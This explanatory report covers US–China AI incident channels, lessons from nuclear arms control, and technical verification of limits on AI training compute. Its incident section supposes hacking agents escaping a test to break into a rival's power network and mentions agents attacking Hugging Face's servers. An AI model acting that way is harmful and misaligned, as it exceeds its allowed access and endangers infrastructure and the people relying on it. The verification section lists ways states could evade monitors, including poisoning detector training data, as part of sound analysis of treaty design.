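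It did not prevent every collision, and it could not settle disputes about where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans could sail through Soviet territorial waters.

Rules for AI agents could follow the same pattern. Two governments might agree to keep their agents out of hospitals and nuclear command systems, to test hacking agents only on isolated networks, and to review incidents every year. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

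The comparison is limited because AI agents are harder to identify than ships. A captain can usually tell which navy a ship belongs to, but an engineer who finds an AI agent in a power company's network may not know who sent it. The Cooperative AI Foundation has called for standard identifiers for AI agents, which could help with accidents, but a state attacking in secret would leave them off. Most advanced agents also belong to companies, so each government would have to make its companies follow the rules.

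### What unofficial talks add

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. Track 1.5 talks include some officials, usually in a personal capacity. Both can continue when leaders refuse to speak to each other. If a president makes a threatening speech, an official who knows a counterpart on the other side can ask what it meant, and may learn that it was intended for a domestic audience.

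These talks can also introduce ideas that official negotiators are not ready to discuss. In the 1960s, American scientists used the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons, to argue that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race. Many Soviet officials at first thought such defences were obviously good, but in 1972 the two governments agreed to limit them. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista traced part of the change in Soviet policy to such contacts. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign, including the cost of competing with the United States.

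Some better-controlled evidence suggests that meeting people from the other side changes attitudes. Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage (2005) studied a four-day peace workshop for young people from different ethnic groups in Sri Lanka. A year later, participants felt more empathy for the other groups than similar young people who had not attended, and they gave more money to help poor children from another group. However, the participants did not make government policy, and the civil war continued until 2009. Experts whose views change at a Track II meeting also still have to persuade their governments.

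Founders Pledge recommended Track II and Track 1.5 programmes because the theory was strong, some evidence supported it and the risks seemed small. That is a reasonable case for a cheap measure, but it does not show how often the talks change a decision.

Unofficial talks on AI are already under way. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The list bound no government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been holding talks on AI and security since 2019. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The unofficial talks may have made this agreement easier, but it was modest enough that the leaders could have reached it without them.

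### The US–China agreement of September 2026

The United States and China announced their AI dialogue and incident channel after Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ by only a few words.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
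| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The two texts probably mean the same thing, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. In a dispute, though, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary chatbot could argue that the channel was only for superintelligence in the usual sense.

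The word "next" appears in both texts because the two sides had already talked about AI that month. Qin (2026) reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade talks. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss AI.

The Chinese government has been careful not to present the new arrangement as a substitute for wider rules. A reporter asked a Foreign Ministry spokesperson whether China was moving towards the American preference for a narrow focus on safety and warnings. The spokesperson said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

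The United States and China are working on military communication separately from the AI channel. They agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported. A military working group on crisis communication then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The AI channel came out of talks led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If an AI incident looked like a military attack, officials would need to know which channel to use.

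In September, Bessent named runaway AI agents among the main risks on which the US and Chinese governments hoped to reach a common view, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, he described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge.

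Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Neither government has announced a duty to reply or a deadline for doing so, which may be the most important omission given what happened in 2001.

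Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, identifies a deeper disagreement over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. Governments can keep embarrassing accidents quiet if each decides for itself, but letting the harmed government decide would allow it to demand explanations for almost anything.

The same commentary retells a CNN story about an AI error that nearly caused a confrontation. An American military analyst reportedly used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board it when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped them. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the case.

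If the story is accurate, it is a useful test of the proposed channel. The Americans could have asked China about the cargo, but China would have denied carrying nuclear parts even if it was. A careful reader inside the American military caught the error. It is also unclear whether the United States would have had to report the error afterwards, since nothing had happened to the ship.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

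The next day, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions, a much smaller category. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. Because the two governments describe the principle so differently, it is hard to hold either of them to it.

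Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue. Unless the governments count the leaders' own conversation as the promised November exchange, it is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### An AI agent attacks a rival's power company

Suppose an American AI company is testing a group of hacking agents, and they escape the test and break into a Chinese power company's network. This is plausible, since Huxiu's list of recent incidents includes an attack by AI agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same could happen with the countries reversed.

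Chinese engineers notice the intrusion and trace it to American data centres. The American government may know less than they do, because the company may not have noticed the escape or may still be deciding whether to report it. If China calls first, an honest American official would have to say that nobody knows yet what happened. An official who fears looking foolish or guilty might prefer not to answer the call.

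Suppose instead that the company reports the escape quickly and the American government sends an alert. Some of China's questions are much easier to answer than others.

| China's question | What a message can do | What China could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts and servers are the agents using? | Give a list at once | Whether the list matches the traffic in its own networks |
| How can we stop them? | Explain what to block or switch off | Whether the instructions work |
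| Did anyone order the attack? | Deny it | The agents' instructions and activity logs, if it can tell that nobody has altered them |
| Have you shut down every copy? | Promise that this is done | Data-centre records, and whether the attacks stop |
| Will you keep what the agents stole? | Promise to delete it | Very little, since copying data leaves the original unchanged |

The channel is most useful for the first two questions, because both governments want the attack to end and Chinese engineers can test the answers themselves within minutes. For the other three, China has to decide how much to trust the United States.

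A rough calculation shows how little a bare denial might achieve. Suppose China initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects the American government to call and claim an accident in 90 per cent of real accidents, but also in 80 per cent of deliberate attacks, because an attacker would want an excuse. After the call, the chance that the attack was deliberate is

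*(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 37 per cent*

If no call comes, the same assumptions give 57 per cent. So having a channel may mainly make silence more suspicious. This is helpful if silence usually means guilt, but dangerous if the government is silent because its own company has told it nothing.

Now suppose the American government also hands over a command that shuts the agents down. China expects the Americans to do this in 60 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, since an attacker would be giving up its own operation. The chance that the attack was deliberate then falls to 10 per cent. If China would retaliate whenever that chance was above 30 per cent, the shutdown command would prevent a retaliation that the call alone would not have stopped.

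These numbers are invented, and a clever attacker might sacrifice one operation to protect another. Still, the example suggests that the governments should spend less time on the telephone itself and more on what to send with a message. They could agree beforehand on a standard incident report, which logs companies must keep, and how long each side has to reply. They could also practise with a harmless incident every few months to check that messages get answered.

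The American government would still have to weigh what it would give away by sharing evidence. Logs that show nobody ordered the attack might also reveal how the company builds its agents, or which flaws in Chinese software the agents can exploit. If officials have not decided in advance what they are willing to share, they may spend the first hours arguing with the company and their own intelligence agencies while the agents are still inside the network.

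## What has arms control achieved, and why is AI a hard case for it?

Arms control could prevent more of the harm from a race than a hotline could, because it changes what states build. Past treaties probably did some good, although researchers struggle to show how much. The most successful ones limited things that a rival could count without learning much else, which is difficult to do with AI.

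### Did a treaty slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects those members' civilian nuclear plants.

Judged by simple counts, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty looks successful. According to Stafford and Trager, about 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons, and only nine have done so. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn from the treaty. No state has built a weapon while the treaty and its inspections applied to it, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out.

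But states choose whether to join, so the treaty could look effective even if it did nothing. Suppose it has no effect, and 10 of 100 states want the bomb. If 8 of those 10 stay out, along with 12 states that have other objections, then 40 per cent of the outsiders want the bomb, compared with 2.5 per cent of the members.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared members with non-members that otherwise looked alike in a given year. They estimated that members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons each year, about one-sixth of the 6.65 per cent chance for non-members.

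CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but notes that researchers cannot fully match countries on their interest in nuclear weapons because governments hide it. A hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse the result, though a smaller one could still inflate it. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The treaty probably helped, but the sixfold difference is best read as an optimistic estimate.

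### Half a century of superpower limits

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear forces in 1972. The SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. SALT I did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted several to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A limit on AI chips could have the same weakness if developers respond by getting more out of each chip.

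The number of deployed warheads began to fall in the late 1980s, before the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991. The treaty, which allowed each side about 6,000 deployed warheads, therefore cannot have been the only cause of the decline. The Cold War was ending, and each side already had far more warheads than it needed to destroy the other. The treaty may still have made the cuts deeper or harder to reverse.

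Its successor, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The United States and Russia signed it on 8 April 2010, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and it allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. In 2021 they extended it for five years without conditions, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. But inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

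New START expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty that limits the size of the two largest nuclear arsenals. President Putin had offered to respect New START's central limits for another year, but President Trump declined and said he wanted a wider arrangement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. The United States had already left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

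If New START was holding warhead numbers down, they should now start to rise. But China's nuclear build-up could lead the United States to add warheads anyway, so a rise would not show how much the treaty had achieved.

Arms control treaties have demonstrably removed some weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* goes too far, though, in claiming that they have "demonstrably decreased" the likelihood and potential severity of war, because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without them.

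Governments also had more than one aim in arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. The United States has therefore sought advantage through arms control and still reached agreements that the other side accepted. This precedent bears on a common objection to AI agreements, that China would negotiate only to gain an advantage.

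### Why inspection can be dangerous

Arms control is rare even though arming is expensive. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this fear is only part of the reason. A state could always let its rival inspect its weapons, but the rival may learn too much from the inspection.

In their model, a deal requires inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement) but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal (the security requirement).

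A simplified example shows how the two interact. States A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Without a deal, A gets 50, B gets 30, and they lose the other 20 through fighting or arming. B could start a secret weapons programme that costs 2 a year and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding each year. Success would raise B's share from 30 to 80.

A can offer B the 20 that a deal saves, as a reward for not arming. Compared with having no deal, a year of cheating is worth 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8 to B. But B loses the reward if the programme succeeds, since everyone will then know about it, or if it fails and A detects it. If A's chance of detecting a failed attempt is *d*, B stays honest when

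*(0.2 + 0.8d) × 20 ≥ 8*

which requires *d* to be at least 25 per cent. If A's satellites and spies are that good, the deal needs no inspectors. If they would catch B only 10 per cent of the time, B has to let inspectors in.

Suppose that inspectors also learn where B is vulnerable. B can always expel them and arm openly, which is worth −2 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 38, so a deal must leave B at least 38 and A at most 62. A deal is still possible if the inspectors' information would let A get 60 by attacking. But if it would let A get 70, A would attack, so B keeps the inspectors out and there is no deal.

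Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It came close to building a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War, but had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Yet it obstructed inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors who investigated the programmes would also learn about his security. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it still had something to hide.

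The great powers faced a milder version of the problem between the world wars. They agreed to limit battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, and relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain also opposed inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

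In the 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept the same terms for its own sites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead allowed limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

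These cases fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations. Between the failed and successful rounds of the missile talks, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet leadership decided that its military had exaggerated the danger of inspections. Either better inspection methods or the new leader could explain the agreement. In a later book, described in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can itself make arms control possible.

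### What would inspectors learn about AI?

According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict between transparency and security is worst when a capability is small, quick to deploy, similar to civilian technology and close to other secrets. Much of AI has all these features, but how serious the problem is depends on what a treaty limits.

| What a treaty limits | What a rival can see from outside | What inspectors might also learn |
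|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Nearly everything that matters | Inspectors are unnecessary |
| Very large data centres | Buildings, cooling and power lines | Fairly little, if they only count |
| The models a data centre trains | Almost nothing | Algorithms, data and customers' secrets |
| How an army uses AI | Almost nothing | War plans and weaknesses |

A limit on new buildings would be the easiest to check, but it would leave a lot uncontrolled because a state could still improve its algorithms. Checking the limits that would affect behaviour most directly would require states to reveal the most information.

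Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect everything and report only whether the state was complying. The confidential intermediary described earlier would do something similar for negotiations. In principle, using a third party avoids the conflict altogether, but both states must believe that it will not leak or lie. Technical work on verification, the subject of the next section, tries to reduce the conflict.

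### Limits on AI have a different price

Limiting missiles leaves states more money for schools or hospitals, and few civilians lose anything by it. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that AI is different because the models with military uses will also cure diseases, speed up science and create wealth. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*: states want to stop costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses.

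Suppose a missile treaty would save a state 10. The state gains from signing unless the treaty reduces its security by more than it saves. Now suppose an AI treaty would also save 10, but the state would lose benefits to medicine and growth worth 30. The state gains only if the treaty reduces the expected harm from the race by more than 20.

This is a good argument against a permanent ban on advanced AI, but a weaker one against other limits. A rule against AI control of nuclear launches would not deprive civilians of any benefits. A one-year pause would delay the benefits without destroying them, although it would harm people who would otherwise have been cured that year. And a state cannot count the benefits of a system it is likely to lose control of.

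Once a state has enough nuclear warheads to destroy its rival, extra ones add little, so it can give some up without losing much. Stafford and Trager expect AI to be different, because each advance may bring more economic and military benefits and could lead to a breakthrough. States would then have less reason to stop at any particular level.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory instead of a limit. The American and Chinese governments would merge two of their leading AI companies, fund the merged company generously, and each receive its own version of every model. They would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so neither state would have to fall behind.

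The proposal for a joint laboratory acknowledges that either government could develop a better model in secret. Its answer is to make the joint laboratory the best in the world, but neither government could be certain that it was. The proposal therefore needs some of the same monitoring as a treaty, and governments that distrust each other may find a merger even harder to accept than inspections.

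### Trading technology for restraint

The bargain that Stafford and Trager analyse, technology in return for restraint, would let the laggard keep many of the civilian benefits of AI.

In each period of the model, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery. Each discovery has some chance of being the transformative one that ends the race. Research may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research, and for each new discovery it gives the other state one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If either state breaks the bargain, the race resumes for good.

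In one of their numerical examples, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. The bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather race than share. Making defeat less damaging can also make the bargain impossible, because the leader then has less reason to share in return for the laggard's restraint.

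Paying the laggard to stop racing can work less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays, the gap keeps growing, and eventually the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

Stafford and Trager also consider the case where the leader cannot see the laggard's research at all. A laggard that cheats has to pay for the research, and openly using a secret discovery would reveal that it cheated. An accident could also expose the programme. If transformative AI is probably many discoveries away, or accidents are likely or damaging, secret research is not worthwhile and the bargain can hold.

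The laggard may not know how many discoveries the leader has made. In that case, the two can agree that the leader will share one discovery at fixed intervals, so the laggard only has to check that each one arrives. This deal is less reliable, because an honest leader could have an unlucky run and have nothing new to share, which would end the deal. But for some values in the model, both sides still prefer it to a race.

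Monitoring therefore need not be perfect, but the bargain needs more of it as transformative AI gets closer, because secret research becomes more tempting. The laggard also accepts that the leader will win. The model ends there, but a real government would want to know what would protect it from the winner.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to a treaty that let others keep them, and accepted it only after negotiators added promises of civilian nuclear technology. But Stafford and Trager cite several studies in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. Sharing ordinary AI could be even riskier, because it may be more similar to dangerous AI than a nuclear power station is to a bomb.

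### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States would obey a treaty because its courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not. China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it sped up.

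They also think that inspectors would have nothing useful to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any visible change. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise, and to move as fast as possible.

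They have some historical support. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers knew but did not act. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, argues that Washington is often reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This is a serious problem for any deal that relies on punishment, since detecting violations does not deter a rival that expects no response.

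But in the German case, enforcement failed more than inspection did. Coe and Vaynman report that Britain and France thought the intrusive supervision of Germany had worked, and Britain worried about what it would miss once the inspectors left. A study in War on the Rocks concludes that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. For example, the Soviet Union built a radar that broke the ABM Treaty. American satellites found it in 1983, and the Soviet government later admitted the breach and dismantled the radar.

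Supporters of limits can also use part of Dodge and Hochberg's case. If the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, China would find it harder to build a large secret programme. If chips are too easy to smuggle for a treaty to work, they will also get past export controls. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that some do. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the allied advantage has a half-life of five to ten years, so denying China these inputs would give the allies time but wouldn't settle what happens afterwards.

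An export ban also widens the gap between the two states, and in the bargaining model a state that expects to fall far behind has more reason to attack. A treaty that both states kept would reduce the fear of falling behind.

Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion about inspections without assuming that China is especially dishonest. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspecting a leading AI model might therefore reveal information about all of a country's tanks and aircraft, whereas an IAEA inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about them.

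They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members could put digital watermarks in military systems or run them on separate hardware. They cite rockets as a precedent. American and Soviet missiles and space launchers were at first deployed in similar ways, but became easy to tell apart after the armed forces put missiles in underground silos and civilian agencies kept their rockets above ground.

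The comparison is imperfect because a silo is hard to disguise, while a state can hide a military AI system by leaving out the watermark. Although a watermark can prove that a system is military, its absence does not prove that the system is civilian. The cartel would also do little about neglected safety, because companies could keep racing to build dangerous civilian models.

In the same collection, Brundage argues that competition is already leading developers to cut corners, and calls for basic safety standards, verification and incentives to comply. Fearon, in another chapter, doubts that advanced AI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike. He worries more that AI could help small groups build biological or chemical weapons. Rival governments share an interest in preventing that, so they may find it easier to agree on safeguards against such groups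 than on limits to their own power.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* supports limits in principle but accepts that it may be too early for them. Companies lead AI development, the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate, and inspectors have no instrument comparable to a radiation detector for telling whether a model is dangerous. The paper recommends starting with confidence-building measures, which make military programmes more transparent without capping them.

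### From declarations to limits that a rival can check

Most official agreements on military AI are declarations of intent that provide no way to check compliance. To be checkable, a limit must apply to something observable and specify who may inspect it. It works best when both sides know what will follow a breach.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

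The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is welcome, but neither side can see the other's launch procedures. The statement also doesn't define how much control is enough, and a president who has three minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation is still formally making the decision.

Support for broader declarations has fallen among the states that matter most, the United States and China. At the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, both endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries supported a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

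Britain is now trying a wider approach. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

| Agreement | What states promise | What a rival could check |
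|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Humans will control nuclear use | Almost nothing |
| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | To follow principles for military AI | Published policies, but hardly any practice |
| Manchester Compact, proposed | Oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Possibly whether the checks took place |
| New START, until 2026 | No more than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | Numbers and locations, by satellite and inspection |

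Declarations can still be useful because they give officials an agreed phrase to build on and make it easier for people inside a government to object when a programme ignores it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests steps that would make "human control" more specific, including audit logs, independent review and stricter approval for AI systems close to nuclear weapons. A government could adopt these on its own, then show a rival part of the evidence that it had done so.

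The Compact's independent checks are its most promising part and the one most likely to meet resistance. Governments would have to decide who does the checking, which models and records the inspectors may see, and what happens if a company refuses. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, which suggests that Britain will more easily win American support for a statement about human control than for access to an American laboratory.

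## How far can technical work on verification remove the obstacles?

Verification involves both technical work and diplomacy, because engineers build the monitoring instruments and governments decide whether to allow them in and how to respond when the instruments detect a possible violation.

Consider a single rule: nobody may train an AI model with more than an agreed amount of computing. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one step of arithmetic, and a strict limit might be 10²⁴ FLOP. If a chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 29,000 chip-days:

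*10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29,000*

A thousand chips would finish it in a month, while 16 chips would need about five years.

A state could break this rule by understating the size of a run it has declared, by hiding a run in a data centre that inspectors know about, or by training in one they don't. A state that breaks the rule will choose whichever route inspectors watch least, so good checks on two of the routes do little to prevent violations if the third is unchecked.

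*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that could cover every route by itself if it worked perfectly.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Secrets at risk | Readiness | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data each chip ran | Models, data and chip designs | Years from resisting a determined state | Exploit or plant a flaw in the chip |
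| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Data passing between machines | Designs and partial components | Disguise the data or move it another way |
| Power and other sensors, plus re-running samples of work | Chips doing more than the operator declared | Little from sensors, but code and models from re-running | Small experiments | Make training resemble permitted work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Projects that staff know about | Whatever staff know | Could start soon | Use a few loyal, closely watched people |
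| Staff interviews | Accounts that conflict | Whatever staff let slip | Could start soon | Choose people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and messages | Anything that spies find | Already in use | Counterintelligence |

### A hidden run in a known data centre

The main way to catch a hidden run is compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which the operator logs what its chips did, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared work to check that the log is accurate. The data centre passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

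Sampling is a powerful tool here. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however long the log is:

*1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96*

Measuring the unexplained remainder is harder. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use almost 10 per cent of them. The same run would use about 1 per cent in a data centre with 100,000 chips, where an instrument with a 2 per cent error could miss it. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to be imprecise, and they designed their layers for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. Three thousand chips working for 90 days would perform about nine times the example's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

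Sensors have improved since then. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, answering requests and training. A detection program fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

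Kimpson compares this with two earlier experiments, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, whose programs learned from labelled examples of training. They were 97 and 98 per cent accurate, but the detection rate fell as low as 43 per cent against a disguise missing from the examples. A program that learns only from permitted work doesn't depend on inspectors guessing the disguise in advance.

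However, the H200 in Kimpson's experiment ran a very small model, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the detector. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would also receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large run would use many chips, but the experiment did not test this.

The recordings of permitted work are another weak point. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal. It may then miss hidden training without raising false alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have no reason to suspect a fault. Contaminating about 5 per cent of one set of recordings was enough to hide one of the disguised runs completely. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chips while they make the recordings.

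A network tap monitors data rather than electricity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of all the data passing through them, a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. Inspectors keep the fingerprints and can later ask the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers compare it with the declared work.

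The operator also needs to know that the device sends nothing but fingerprints. The design uses passive splitters, which divide a beam of light, so the operator can see everything that goes to the inspectors. Neither side has to trust a processor the other made. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, which is very little work by the standards of arms control. With the device in place, a hidden run could still happen, but it would be hard to send the finished model out through the cables. Somebody could still carry the model out on a drive, so the building would also need guards and cameras.

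Features built into the chips could provide the most exact verification, because each chip could sign a certificate of what it ran. But these features would have to withstand tampering by a state that owns the chips and perhaps designed them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that uses counters chips already have, but the method needs extra hardware protection to stop an owner from switching the counters off or faking their readings. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

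Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a run obeyed the rule without revealing anything else about the run, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems that must be solved before proofs about AI are practical.

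### A data centre that nobody declared

These instruments help only if inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as violations require less computing.

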